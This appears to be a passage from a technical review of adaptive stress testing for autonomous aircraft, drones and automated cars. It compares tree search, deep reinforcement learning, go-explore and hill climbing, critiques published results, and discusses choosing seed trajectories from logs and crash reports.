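Q(s, x) is the branch's average reward, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, and N(s, x) is the number of times the search has taken the branch. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration, and Lee and colleagues used 100. Suppose a node has had 100 visits, and one branch has been taken 60 times and averages −300, while another has been taken ten times and averages −320. The second term adds 28 to the first branch and 68 to the other, for scores of −272 and −252. The search therefore takes the branch with the worse average, because it has tried that branch less often. As that branch's visits accumulate, the second term shrinks, and the branch stays ahead only if its results improve.

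This rule works for chess, where a position has a few dozen moves, but a disturbance can take any value in a continuous range. If the search tried a new disturbance on every visit, it would never take the same branch twice, and the tree would never grow beyond the first step. Progressive widening prevents this by adding a branch to a node only while it has fewer than k × N(s)^α branches. With Lee and colleagues' settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node with 100 visits can have about 25 branches and one with 2,000 visits about 320. A search of 2,000 iterations therefore tries about 320 different first disturbances and spends the remaining iterations exploring those already in the tree.

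Tree search is better at choosing between disturbances than at refining them. Lee and colleagues' search controls only random seeds, so it can't adjust a disturbance slightly. If a branch leads to a collision but contains one needlessly large sensor error, the search can only draw another complete disturbance, which may be no better. Q is also an average, so one near-collision among fifty ordinary rollouts barely raises it, although the tester cares only about the best rollout. The best rollout usually comes from the random part of an iteration, which the tree does not store, so the algorithm saves that rollout separately.

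### Two early applications to aircraft

ACAS X watches for approaching aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. Lee and colleagues simulated encounters of up to 50 one-second steps. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction. The pilots obeyed their first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. Lee and colleagues took the starting positions for two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US airspace based on radar data, and chose them so that a conflict was likely.

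With 2,000 iterations per encounter, tree search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, it found one in 25 of 100. These are success rates for the search, not estimates of how often aircraft nearly collide. For the other encounters, nobody knows whether the search missed a near-collision or there was none. When Lee and colleagues gave tree search and Monte Carlo sampling the same computing time on the same laptop, tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while Monte Carlo sampling found none at any time limit they tried.

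The three-aircraft search exposed a problem in the design of ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs by telling one to climb and the other to descend. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from two neighbours normally stays level while they fly around it. In several of the failures, all three aircraft received contradictory messages, so they didn't separate vertically. The developers already knew that pairwise coordination could cause this, which is some evidence that the search finds real weaknesses. Many of the two-aircraft failures were less useful because they required a pilot to fly in a way that pilots rarely do.

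Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system it was to replace, and rewarded the search for near-collisions that occurred under one system but not the other. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best rollouts from each. Only ACAS X failed in 28 of these 27,000 rollouts, and when they reversed the roles, only TCAS failed in 39. They describe this as 39.3% more failures for TCAS, but that figure counts some encounters several times. The 28 rollouts came from ten encounters and the 39 from 22, so TCAS alone failed in more than twice as many encounters as ACAS X alone.

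*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied tree search to software that turns a flight plan into a detailed path for the autopilot. The search chose up to 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles and the wind at each. A failure was a turn whose stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from its angle and radius. The software needs a complete flight plan, so the search ran it only at the end of each rollout and passed the result back up the tree.

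Each method ran the software 5,000 times. Tree search found 4,394 failures and Monte Carlo sampling found five. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits its sampling distribution to the most promising rollouts so far, found 24. A random sample of routes from the navigation database, the developers' usual source of tests, produced none. Tree search behaved much like random sampling for roughly the first 500 runs, then began to exploit the failures it had found. Many of the 4,394 result from two identical waypoints in a row, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some failures differ only slightly. The count therefore measures how well the search finds more failures like those it has already found, rather than how many faults the software has. It is also unclear how often flight plans that cause failures would occur in service, since the sample of database routes contained none.

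Their reward also shows how easily a search can be misdirected. They score a rollout as log p − d, where the miss distance d is 100 × log(10 / discrepancy in feet), and multiply the score by 100 if the rollout fails. The multiplier was meant as a bonus, but it makes a negative score worse. Suppose log p is −100. A plan with a discrepancy of 11 feet is a failure and scores about −9,050, while a harmless plan with a discrepancy of 0.2 feet scores about −491. At this log p, the multiplier raises the score only when the discrepancy exceeds about 27 feet. Tree search still succeeded because it found much larger discrepancies. On a system with only slight failures, the same reward would have steered the search away from those failures.

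Moss and colleagues report that the failures found by tree search were also more likely than those found by random sampling. This is hard to confirm because their formula divides one log-probability by another, and if both are negative, a larger ratio means a less likely failure.

### Deep reinforcement learning

A neural network can make the small corrections that tree search can't. At each step, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve for every number in the disturbance, and the search draws the disturbance from those curves. After each batch of rollouts, the algorithm estimates which disturbances led to more reward than expected and changes the network's weights to make those disturbances more likely. It also limits the size of each update so that one lucky batch can't undo what the network has learned.

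Koren and colleagues compared this method with tree search in the first crosswalk study. The table gives their results. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Start of the scenario | Tree search: steps as published | Tree search: steps per run | Deep learning: steps | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward with sensor noise removed | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
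| One pedestrian, 2 m from lane centre | 491 million | 4.91 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from lane centre | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did, but their figures give 43% for the second scenario. They also multiplied tree search's average over 100 runs by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result, and they describe no such multiplication for deep reinforcement learning. Per run, tree search needed about six times as many steps as deep reinforcement learning in the first scenario and 16 times as many in the third, but far fewer in the second. This comparison is still uneven, because the tree search count ends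 at the first collision, while the deep reinforcement learning count runs until the policy has converged.

The evidence on likelihood is stronger. Deep learning found the more likely collision in every scenario, even after the researchers recalculated tree search's reward as if its sensor errors were zero. Those errors were small but occurred at every step, so their penalties added up. With two pedestrians, a single seed determined both their movements, so tree search couldn't make one move less erratically without changing how the other moved. The pedestrian was to blame for the collisions in the first and third scenarios, and only the collision in the second suggested a repair, which was to make the car watch for people before they step off the kerb.

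The first network took the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian as input, so it didn't treat the simulator as a black box. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* replaced it with a recurrent network, which takes the previous disturbance as input and keeps a memory from step to step. Since the disturbances determine the rollout, the network can use its memory of them in place of the simulator's hidden state.

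The same network can take the starting conditions as input and learn a policy for a family of scenarios. The study varied five of these conditions, including the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, and divided each range in two, which gives 32 combinations. At the centres of these combinations, tree search found a collision in 21 cases, the original network in 29 and the recurrent network in 30. Each method needed a separate search for every combination, so dividing each range in three would have required 243 searches. A single recurrent network trained on the whole range found collisions at 25 of the 32 centres. When the researchers ran it from several starting points within each combination and kept the best result, it found collisions in all 32.

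The single network's best collision at a centre scored −98.85, compared with −125.51 for the separately trained recurrent networks, so training on related scenarios seems to have helped it find likelier failures. But it missed collisions at several centres where a separate search probably found one, since 30 of the separate searches succeeded. The score of 32 out of 32 also came from an easier test, because the other methods had only one starting point per combination.

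### Searching without directions

All three learned searches for crosswalk and aircraft failures used a distance term that rewarded near misses. Without that term, the reward for likely disturbances can steer a search away from failures. For example, two rollouts might both end without a collision. In one, the pedestrian walks normally, and the rollout loses 50 points for its disturbances. In the other, the pedestrian swerves, the car brakes late and stops a few centimetres short, and the rollout loses 400 points for its disturbances. Both also lose the same fixed amount for ending without a failure. The first scores higher, so the algorithm makes ordinary walking more likely and moves away from the collision it had almost found.

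Until the first failure occurs, the search therefore depends on luck, and dividing a scenario into more steps makes a lucky find less likely because random pushes tend to cancel out. Suppose the pedestrian's acceleration at each step is an independent draw with standard deviation σ, and the scenario lasts T seconds in steps of Δ seconds. The total change in the pedestrian's speed then has a standard deviation of σ√(TΔ). Over five seconds, this is 0.71σ with steps of 0.1 seconds and 0.50σ with steps of 0.05 seconds. If a collision requires a change of three standard deviations with the longer steps, it requires 4.2 with the shorter steps, which is about 120 times less likely, even though the street and the car are the same.

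In 2020, Koren and Kochenderfer reported that deep reinforcement learning found no crosswalk failures without a distance term, and that tree search stopped finding failures once the number of steps doubled. Adding a distance term helps only if an engineer can write a good one. For flight plans, Moss and colleagues concluded from their results that their miss distance was a noisy guide to how close a plan was to failure.

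### Go-explore

Go-explore comes from research on video games in which the player receives no points until completing a long series of tasks. A player acting at random often reaches the first few rooms but almost never reaches the later ones. Go-explore saves promising situations, returns to one, and explores from there instead of from the start. A second phase trains a policy from the best result, but the first phase can be used alone as a search method.

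Koren and Kochenderfer adapted this first phase to the crosswalk. The search keeps a pool of cells, each containing a sequence of disturbances and an estimate of its value. It picks a cell, replays its disturbances to return to that point in the simulation, and continues with disturbances drawn uniformly at random. It adds each new cell it reaches to the pool. If it reaches an existing cell with a better score or by a shorter route, it replaces that cell's sequence with the new one.

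In the games, a cell corresponds to a simplified picture of the screen. A black-box simulator provides no such picture, so Koren and Kochenderfer identify a cell by its time step and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. This works with almost any simulator, but it can put importantly different situations in the same cell. For example, a hard push at step 20 belongs to the same cell whether the pedestrian is already in front of the car or still on the pavement. The pool is therefore more a record of the disturbances tried at each step than of the traffic situations reached.

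The search picks cells at random, in proportion to a score. With Koren and Kochenderfer's settings, and leaving out a negligible constant, the score is

v × (1 + 0.1/√(chosen + 0.001) + 0.3/√(seen + 0.001)).

"Chosen" is the number of times the search has started from the cell, and "seen" is the number of times the search has reached it. The value v combines the cell's own reward with the value of the best cell that follows it, so a good discovery raises the value of every cell on the path to it. The expression in brackets equals 4.5 for a cell seen once and never chosen. It drops to 1.3 when the cell has been chosen once and seen twice, and to 1.04 after 100 of each. The formula strongly favours trying every cell once, and after that the choice depends mostly on v. Crosswalk rewards are zero or negative, so anyone who reimplements the method has to rescale v to be positive first. Otherwise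 the expression in brackets would make untried cells less attractive.

Unlike tree search, go-explore can restart directly from a promising moment deep in a rollout, without choosing a path from the root each time. That is probably why it still found failures in the 100-step crosswalk. But go-explore returns to cells by replay, so a flaky simulator undermines both it and local search.

### Learned search against random search

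A replication from driving research shows why it is risky to rely on comparisons between learned and random search without checking the baseline. The early aircraft results, which make learned search look far better, are comparisons of this kind. In 2023, Haq and colleagues presented MORLOT, which uses reinforcement learning to break several safety requirements at once, and reported that it beat random search. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in the CARLA driving simulator in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested TransFuser, a neural network driver that had topped CARLA's public ranking. The search controlled the vehicle in front, a pedestrian and the weather, with the goal of breaking six requirements, such as staying in lane and avoiding the vehicle in front.

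Giamattei and colleagues found an option in the original code that changed how the program detected collisions. By default, random search used only the calculated distance between objects, which often stayed just above zero during a collision, while MORLOT also used the simulator's collision sensors. They ran random search with and without the sensors, with 20 four-hour runs for each method on each route. The table shows the average number of violations per run.

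| Route | MORLOT | Random search, distances only | Random search, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

Once random search had the sensors, its coverage of the six requirements was statistically indistinguishable from MORLOT's, so MORLOT's apparent advantage had come from the measurement.

Giamattei and colleagues gave two reasons why MORLOT hadn't learned. It stores its experience in a table with a row for each state, and describes a state with 19 variables, most of them continuous, so almost every state was new and it could rarely use what it had stored. It also always targeted the unbroken requirement that seemed closest to being broken. After breaking the easy ones, it usually spent the rest of its time on collisions with fixed objects such as traffic signs. Getting close to these objects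 earned high rewards but never led to a violation in any run.

For a second experiment, they replaced the table with a neural network, which can treat similar states alike, and gave it a single goal, a collision with the vehicle in front. On the straight and right-turn routes, the network caused about twice as many collisions as random search, a significant difference. On the left-turn route, it caused significantly fewer. The distance term that had fixed the crosswalk searches raised the reward as the two vehicles got closer, so the network learned there to steer the front vehicle back towards the car under test. The vehicles got close but didn't collide. Under random search, the front vehicle mostly ran straight into an obstacle at the start of the bend, where it blocked the lane and TransFuser hit it.

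*Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared two forms of reinforcement learning with random search in a pilot study, then left random search out of the main experiments. A pilot can show that a problem is too hard for random search, but the left-turn result suggests that this can vary from one road to the next, so it would be better to keep the random baseline throughout.

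These studies suggest that learning is most useful when failures are rare and the reward guides the search towards them. The ACAS X prototype met both conditions. TransFuser failed several times in four hours of random testing, so learning could add much less. The competition results follow the same pattern, with random testing ahead on the easy speed requirement but ineffective on the hard one.

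### The case for starting without a failure

Engineers can use whole-space search on a new system before anyone has seen it fail. The search also has some chance of finding a fault nobody expected, because it doesn't depend on a known failure or on an engineer's idea of what a failure should look like.

*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) presents a search for collisions in automated driving and tests it from randomly generated starting scenarios. In three runs of 1,600 steps each, the search found 12 to 14 distinct types of collision per run. It took an average of 20 steps to find its first collision, while Legend, an existing generator of diverse scenarios, took 11. After that, it needed nine steps per collision against Legend's 15. At nine steps per collision, a run produces nearly 180 collisions, so most of them repeat a type already found. Three runs are too few to tell much about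 how consistent the results are.

A search that can explore the whole space may still concentrate on a small part of it. After about 500 runs, the flight plan search mostly tried variations of failures it had already found. Giamattei and colleagues' network found most of its collisions on the straight and right-turn routes by pushing the front vehicle into obstacles on the right. In practice, a learned search that is rewarded for likely failures searches the whole space until it finds its first failure, then becomes increasingly local. Random sampling doesn't narrow in this way, so it is worth reserving some runs for it even after a learned search starts finding failures.

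## Choosing a starting trajectory

A local search stays near its seed trajectory, so the choice of seed largely determines which failures it can find. The seed also has to exist in the simulator. If an earlier search found it there, the tester already has the full list of disturbances and can replay it. To use a drive recorded on the road or a crash described in a report, the tester must first rebuild the event in the simulator, and any mistakes in doing so can look like failures of the system under test.

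### Where seeds come from

| Source | Main cost | Realism | Failures it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure from a whole-space search | The search, including runs that found nothing | Only as good as the simulator and the probability model p | Kinds that are easy to reach |
| Recorded drive or flight | Rebuilding the scene | High at first, lower as the search moves away | Failures close to ordinary operation |
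| Recorded near miss | Rebuilding, plus sorting through logs | The same as for other recordings | Failures that build up gradually |
| Reconstructed crash | Rebuilding from incomplete evidence | A real event with partly guessed details | Kinds that have already happened and that somebody reported |
| State marked by experts | Hours of labelling | Depends on where the states came from | Dangers that people recognise |

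Failures from a whole-space search are the most convenient seeds, because they need no reconstruction and the tester already knows their probability under p. The search can also run in a simulator that needs less compute. But 200 versions of one collision provide only one useful seed, so the tester should keep only one or two failures of each kind and check that they recur.

Near misses are more common than crashes, but they are an unreliable sign of a fault. If another driver swerved and the car under test braked promptly, the near miss is evidence that the car copes well. A car that fails to notice pedestrians on the pavement produces no near miss until one of them steps into its path. The logs may therefore contain the fault a hundred times without a close approach, and a tester who selects recordings by minimum distance will overlook it.

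### Rebuilding a recorded flight

Sending a simulated drone the commands stored in a flight log often fails to reproduce the flight, as Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023) explain in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. The simulated drone differs from the real one in weight, motor power and sensor accuracy, and the wind is different, so one second at full power takes the two drones different distances.

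Their tool, Surrealist, lets the autopilot fly the simulated drone and searches for surroundings in which the drone follows the recorded path. The researchers used one real flight over an empty car park. A drone running PX4, an open-source autopilot, climbed to 3 metres and flew towards a waypoint about 20 metres away, avoiding a cargo container 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide and high. In the simulator, they started with a three-metre cube near the direct route. Surrealist moves, resizes or turns this obstacle, one property at a time, and keeps a change if the simulated path gets closer to the recorded one.

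They measured closeness by dynamic time warping, which pairs the points of two paths in order, allows one flight to be slower than the other, and adds up the distances between the pairs. Over ten runs, the search reduced this total from 384 to 63 on average. With the cube on the other side of the route, the total fell from 116 to 59. The simulator is itself random, and when Khatiri and colleagues compared simulated flights with identical settings, the paths were 58.5 apart on average, so the reconstruction was about as close as the simulator allows. Any tester who rebuilds a recording needs such a comparison to tell a poor reconstruction from ordinary noise.

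A reconstructed scene can reproduce the drone's path without matching the original scene. The final box differed from run to run. In the illustrated run, the search moved the cube 2 metres, turned it 30 degrees and added 2.8 metres to its height, but the resulting box still did not have the container's dimensions. The drone's path depends only on the part of the container that it had to fly around. Two boxes that produce the same path may produce different paths once the tester adds another obstacle, so it is safer to start from several reconstructions or to measure the container.

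The search is also slow. Each candidate box took five simulations, and the search needed about 75 candidates to find its best one, for a total of roughly 375 simulations and three to five hours of computing for one short flight past one obstacle.

Rebuilding a scene works best with the software version the vehicle was running during the recording. If the tester uses a newer version and the simulated path differs from the log, the cause could be an error in the scene or the change in software, and the tester can't tell which from the path alone. Rebuilding the scene with the old version and confirming the match before installing the new one avoids this problem. The tester can't do this when the recording comes from another company's vehicle.

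Adaptive stress testing also needs a list of disturbances, whereas a recording contains positions. In the crosswalk scene, the tester would have to calculate the pedestrian's acceleration from three successive positions. Suppose each recorded position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. At steps of a tenth of a second, the error in the calculated acceleration has a standard deviation of √6 × 0.05/0.1², or about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than a car's deceleration in an emergency stop. The tester therefore needs to smooth the positions first. Otherwise the model p will assign an extremely low probability to an ordinary walk across the road, and a search for more likely failures will mostly remove measurement noise. The sensor errors that occurred during the recording are even harder to recover, because the tester needs an independent record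 of everyone's true position.

### Traffic that cannot react

A container stays where it is whatever the drone does, but drivers and pedestrians respond to a car. When a simulator replays them from a log, they follow their recorded paths regardless of what the tested car does. The replay is realistic as long as the car also follows its recorded path, but the search is meant to make the car do something else.

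Suppose in the log the tested car drives at 20 metres per second, with another car 30 metres behind at the same speed. In the simulation, a sensor error makes the tested car slow to 15 metres per second. The car behind, replayed from the log, keeps its speed, closes the gap at 5 metres per second and hits the tested car six seconds later. A real driver would almost certainly have slowed down. A search that is rewarded for collisions will find this one quickly and return many versions of it.

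Replay can also hide failures. If a driver in the log gave way to the tested car, the replayed driver gives way at the same moment, even if the tested car now arrives earlier and would have forced a conflict.

The alternative is to control the other road users with a model that reacts, such as the Intelligent Driver Model. This eliminates the collision from behind, but also some realistic collisions, because the model doesn't simulate distracted drivers. A reasonable compromise is to replay each road user's recorded path until the tested car is a fixed distance, say a metre, from its own recorded position, and then switch to the model. Road users who could not have seen the tested car can stay on their recorded paths throughout. The tester should also record which vehicle hit which, and examine separately every collision in which a replayed vehicle ran into the tested car.

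### From a safe flight to a crash

The drone study's second experiment looked for failures near a known flight. It started from a simulated flight, not the car park flight, even though the paper's aim was to test near real flights. The drone flew at 10 metres towards a waypoint about 50 metres away, past a box the size of a small building, and back. Surrealist added a second box of the same size 15 metres to the side, where it didn't affect the flight. After that, Surrealist could only move the second box.

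In the seed flight, the drone came no closer than 3.4 metres to any obstacle. In all ten runs of the search, Surrealist found a position for the second box that led to a crash in at least some simulations. Finding one took about four hours on average, with 37 candidate positions simulated ten times each. In the best tests, the drone crashed in 25% of simulations and came closer than the study's safety limit of 1.5 metres in 84%. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the search judged each position by its worst simulation and the published rates appear to come from the same simulations.

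The dangerous positions were those where the drone took different routes in different simulations. When the boxes were closer together, it always flew safely around the left of the first one. The seed flight showed no sign of this weakness, so a seed need not be a near miss if the search controls something that affects the flight enough. But Khatiri and colleagues compared the final tests only with the harmless seed. Without a run that places the second box at random, we can't tell how much the search contributed.

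Later drone-testing competitions provide a rough comparison. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) compared six tools with Surrealist, the baseline. Each tool could run 200 simulations on each of six missions and place up to four boxes. The score rewarded close approaches, large sets of failing tests, few obstacles and varied flight paths. Surrealist scored nothing on three missions and came sixth of seven, with 9.7 points against 53.7 for the winner, WOGAN-UAV.

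A search that samples widely won both of the 2025 competitions. The search, described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025), generates obstacles pseudo-randomly, screens them in a simplified simulator about ten times faster than the full one, and runs only the promising ones in the full simulator. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) reports recalculated results for three missions. The 2025 diversity score falls as the obstacles in different tests overlap more. The pseudo-random generator scored between 0.82 and 0.87. Surrealist scored between 0.18 and 0.21, the lowest of the seven tools compared, evidently because it kept placing its boxes in nearly the same place.

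It did better at finding failures. On one mission in the 2026 comparison its failure score was 18.3, just behind the leader's 19.2. On another it submitted 79 tests, and replays confirmed none of those evaluated as dangerous. The ranking calls for some caution because Shrinah and colleagues included a tool of their own, although the scoring rules came from the competitions.

These results are evidence against Surrealist's search method more than against using recorded flights as seeds. The 2024 missions began with no obstacles, so the tool had no recorded scene to start from. Using more seeds is a simple way to get more variety. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) started Surrealist from six different obstacle positions and ran each test nine times, which produced about 5,000 flight logs.

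Surrealist has also been tried in industry. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes how the tool's developers adapted it to ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot, and spent six months with the manufacturer, ANYbotics. They report that it uncovered failures that manual testing often misses. A company that now tests by hand may therefore gain a good deal from an automated tool, even one that ranks near the bottom in a competition with other automated tools.

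### Crash reports as seeds

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) turns these reports into simulated tests. Each report combines fixed categories, such as road type and what each vehicle was doing, with a short written account of the crash.

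Of 2,295 reports, 1,911 included an account that the company had not blacked out. The researchers then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were driving straight, turning left or turning right, because their simulator, MetaDrive, reproduces those movements easily. That left 235, about a tenth of the total. A tester who relies on this set therefore excludes crashes that involved other movements, such as reversing, regardless of how dangerous those movements are.

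Parashar and Fan sorted the remaining crashes into templates, each defined by the road type, the two movements and whether there was a work zone. Only 14 of the 25 permissible templates occur in the reports. One of them, two vehicles going straight at an intersection with no work zone, accounts for 104 of the 235 crashes. To avoid testing near-duplicates, they grouped the crashes into 20 clusters by template and by the wording of the accounts, and built one scenario for each cluster.

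Clustering changes the mix of crashes considerably. The 104 similar intersection crashes supplied four of the 20 scenarios, while the nine work-zone crashes supplied three. A random draw of 20 reports would be expected to include fewer than one work-zone crash. Clustering therefore suits a tester who wants different kinds of failure, but a tester who wants to estimate the probability of failure has to weight the scenarios by their original frequencies.

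A large language model, GPT-5.2, wrote the scenarios in three steps. It rewrote the account to fit the simulator, converted it into settings such as speeds and gaps, and then adjusted the settings once to bring the vehicles closer together. The other vehicle follows one of three driving programs (normal driving, sudden braking, or accelerating and then braking) rather than a recorded path.

The rewriting makes the scenarios somewhat less realistic. When another driver rear-ended the automated car, the model can substitute a plausible alternative, because such a crash reveals little about the driving software. The reports for one cluster contained no useful details, so the model made up a crash. Parashar and Fan count 17 of the 20 scenarios as matching their templates completely, but at least two of the published accounts behind those 17 contradict the template. In one, the automated car drives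 straight, whereas in the template it turns left.

The system under test was MetaDrive's version of the Intelligent Driver Model, not the software of any vehicle that had crashed, so nobody could check that it behaved as recorded. Parashar and Fan acknowledge that a fixed driving policy limits how faithfully they can reproduce a crash. Four of the 20 scenarios led to a collision immediately. In 14 of the other 16, the adjustment brought the vehicles closer together.

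All four immediate collisions were in scenarios with a work zone, and the researchers observed that the driver reacts less to traffic cones than to vehicles and often hits cones. Work zones appear in just 4% of the crash reports, and one of the four scenarios had one only because the language model added it by mistake. The study doesn't compare its scenarios with ones generated without crash reports, so it's unclear whether the reports helped or whether any test with cones would have done as well.

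### States that people judge dangerous

An expert can look at a traffic situation and say whether it is dangerous, even if they can't describe a whole failure. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* uses such judgements to guide AST. The system under test is a neural network that drives on a three-lane motorway, choosing at each step to change lane, accelerate, brake or carry on. The search gives the eight nearest vehicles the same five options, so there are 5⁸ (390,625) combinations per step. Choices like "change lane" have no natural bell curve, and drivers influence one another, so the researchers had no usable p.

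They first tried to identify critical states from the driver's estimates of how well each action would turn out, counting a state as critical if the best action was much better than the average one. This measure identifies the wrong moments. A car that follows another at a safe distance, with vehicles on both sides, has one good action and several terrible ones, so the state counts as critical although nothing is wrong. When a crash is unavoidable, all the actions are equally bad, so the state doesn't count. Searches guided by this measure found only slightly more dangerous driving than searches guided by the distance to the vehicle ahead.

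People then labelled states from random simulations and earlier searches as dangerous or not, and the researchers trained a second neural network to predict the labels. It makes several predictions for each state, with mean μ and variance σ². The reward at each step before a failure is

(1 − σ²) × β × μ + σ² × h,

where h is the distance measure and β puts the two terms on a similar scale. When the predictions disagree, the reward relies more on h. The shift is small, though, because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed about a quarter. The learned judgement keeps roughly three quarters of the weight even when the network is as unsure as it can be.

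To compare the failures, the researchers calculated the share of steps that break the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances and responses. They tried two starting arrangements of the traffic. In one, the median share rose from 21% with the distance measure to 32% with the human labels. In the other, the distribution had several peaks, which also shifted towards higher shares with the human labels. The study does not report how many simulations each search needed, so it doesn't show which took less computation.

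These figures favour failures in which the danger is prolonged. The search receives a reward at every step before the crash, so it gets a higher total by prolonging the danger, and the measure of success counts dangerous steps. A failure in which the driver behaves well for 40 seconds and then makes one fatal mistake scores low on both. Because p plays no part, the search also has no penalty for making the surrounding vehicles behave in ways that real drivers never would.

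The study uses critical states only to steer a search, but a tester could also use them to choose where the search starts. The tester would find the first state in a recording that experts call dangerous and begin the local search a few seconds earlier. That would concentrate the simulations on the part of the drive where small changes matter, but it would miss dangers that look harmless to a person. Cones may be one such danger, if the labellers assume that any car can see them.

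### Past failures as a guide to future ones

Starting from any of these sources except the uneventful recording assumes that failures, or situations that looked like failures, help find other failures. How well this assumption holds depends mostly on how much the system has changed.

The case for starting from a known failure is strongest for regressions, where a fault returns after an update. Replaying every known failure against each new version takes little computation. A local search around a repaired failure can also show that the repair was too narrow. An engineer who works from one recorded collision may fix little beyond that collision, so that the car now stops for a pedestrian who starts two metres from the lane centre but not for one who starts 20 centimetres further away. A replay of the recorded collision would miss this fault, and only a search of the neighbourhood would find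 it.

The assumption is also plausible for weaknesses that several systems share because they use similar sensors or methods, but the evidence for this is thinner. MetaDrive's simulated driver collided in work zones, as some real automated vehicles had, but it did so because it under-reacts to small obstacles. The real vehicles may have crashed for other reasons.

The assumption is weak for a redesigned system. An automated search finds disturbances timed to the behaviour of the system it tests. If a sensor error at step 30 causes a failure in a planner that decides at step 30, it may have no effect on a planner that decides at step 25. The new planner then passes, but it is vulnerable at a different step, which the old seed doesn't help to locate. For example, the aircraft system ACAS X failed in some rollouts where its predecessor TCAS did not, so no collection of TCAS failures would have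 included them.

Past failures are least informative about situations where no failure has been recorded. Eleven of Parashar and Fan's 25 templates have no crashes. Those situations may be safe, automated vehicles may rarely encounter them, or the companies may have redacted the accounts. The common templates are ambiguous too. Intersections account for 91% of the 235 crashes, but the reports don't include how often vehicles crossed intersections without trouble, so the figure may largely reflect where the companies operate. A tester who chooses seeds in proportion to the reports will test city intersections thoroughly but learn little about motorways, and local search will narrow the test further.

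None of the three studies tests the assumption directly, but a company with a few years of records could. It would run local searches around the failures recorded before a certain date and count how many later failures fall within the neighbourhoods searched. It would then do the same around uneventful recordings, using the same number of simulations. If the two counts are similar, the old failures were no better as starting points than ordinary drives.

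## Perturbing a trajectory and keeping what improves

The simplest local search needs no training. The tester makes a small random change to the seed trajectory, simulates the result, keeps the change if it produces a better failure, and repeats. Programmers call this hill climbing, even when the aim is to minimize a quantity.

1. Copy the current list of disturbances and add a small random number to some or all of its entries.
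2. Simulate the new list from the initial state.
3. If the current rollout is not a failure, accept the new one if it fails or comes closer to failing. If the current rollout is a failure, accept the new one only if it also fails and is more likely under p.
4. Stop if the budget has run out or the search has rejected the last few hundred proposals. Otherwise return to step 1.

Corso and colleagues express the acceptance rule as a single cost. For a harmless rollout the cost is its distance from failure, and for a failing one it is −p, so any failure has a lower cost than any harmless rollout. In practice p can be so small that standard arithmetic rounds it to zero, and all such failures then tie. For a rollout of 600 numbers, each with a standard deviation of one, p is typically around 10⁻³⁷⁰. Using −log p instead avoids the rounding, but −log p is usually positive and may exceed the cost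 of a harmless rollout. It is safer for the program to check first whether each rollout fails, and to compare log-probabilities only between failures.

Corso and colleagues also give a simpler formula, the distance from failure minus λ × p, which may be easier to optimise. But if the tester sets λ too high, an ordinary drive will score better than a collision.

### A collision in ten steps

Suppose a scenario has 300 disturbances, each following a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. Apart from a constant, a rollout's −log p is then half the sum of the squares of its disturbances. In the seed trajectory, ten steps each contain one sensor error of 2.0, all other disturbances are zero, and the car hits the pedestrian. Leaving out the constant, its −log p is 10 × 2.0²/2 = 20.

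Suppose a proposal reduces all ten errors to 1.5, which lowers the cost to 11.25. If the car still hits the pedestrian, the search accepts the proposal, because the new collision is e^8.75, or about 6,300, times more likely than the old one. The next proposal reduces the errors to 1.0, at a cost of 5, but the car brakes in time. The search rejects it, although it is far more likely, and keeps the collision at 1.5. The weakest errors that still cause a collision probably lie between 1.0 and 1.5, so 1.25 would be a sensible next try. A collision there would have a cost of 7.8 and be about 31 times more likely than the one at 1.5.

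Reducing all the errors together may not give the most likely collision. If only five of the ten errors matter, the tester can set the others to zero and leave the five that matter at 2.0. Half the sum of the squared errors is then 10, which is less than 11.25, and the search can then try to reduce the remaining five.

### Why blind changes make a failure less likely

Random perturbation almost never produces a change as tidy as reducing ten errors at once. If the tester instead adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all 300 numbers, each number changes only slightly, but together the changes put the new trajectory about 0.1 × √300, or 1.7 units, from the old one.

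Adding noise to the seed usually raises its cost. The noise is as likely to reduce the ten large errors as to increase them, but the other 290 numbers are at zero, their most likely value, so any change makes them less likely. On average the 300 changes add 300 × 0.1²/2 = 1.5 to the cost, which makes a typical new trajectory about 4.5 times less likely than the seed. Only about one proposal in 100 lowers the cost, by about 0.2 on average. Even if every such proposal still led to a collision, the search would need 40 or more of them to bring the cost from 20 down to 11.25.

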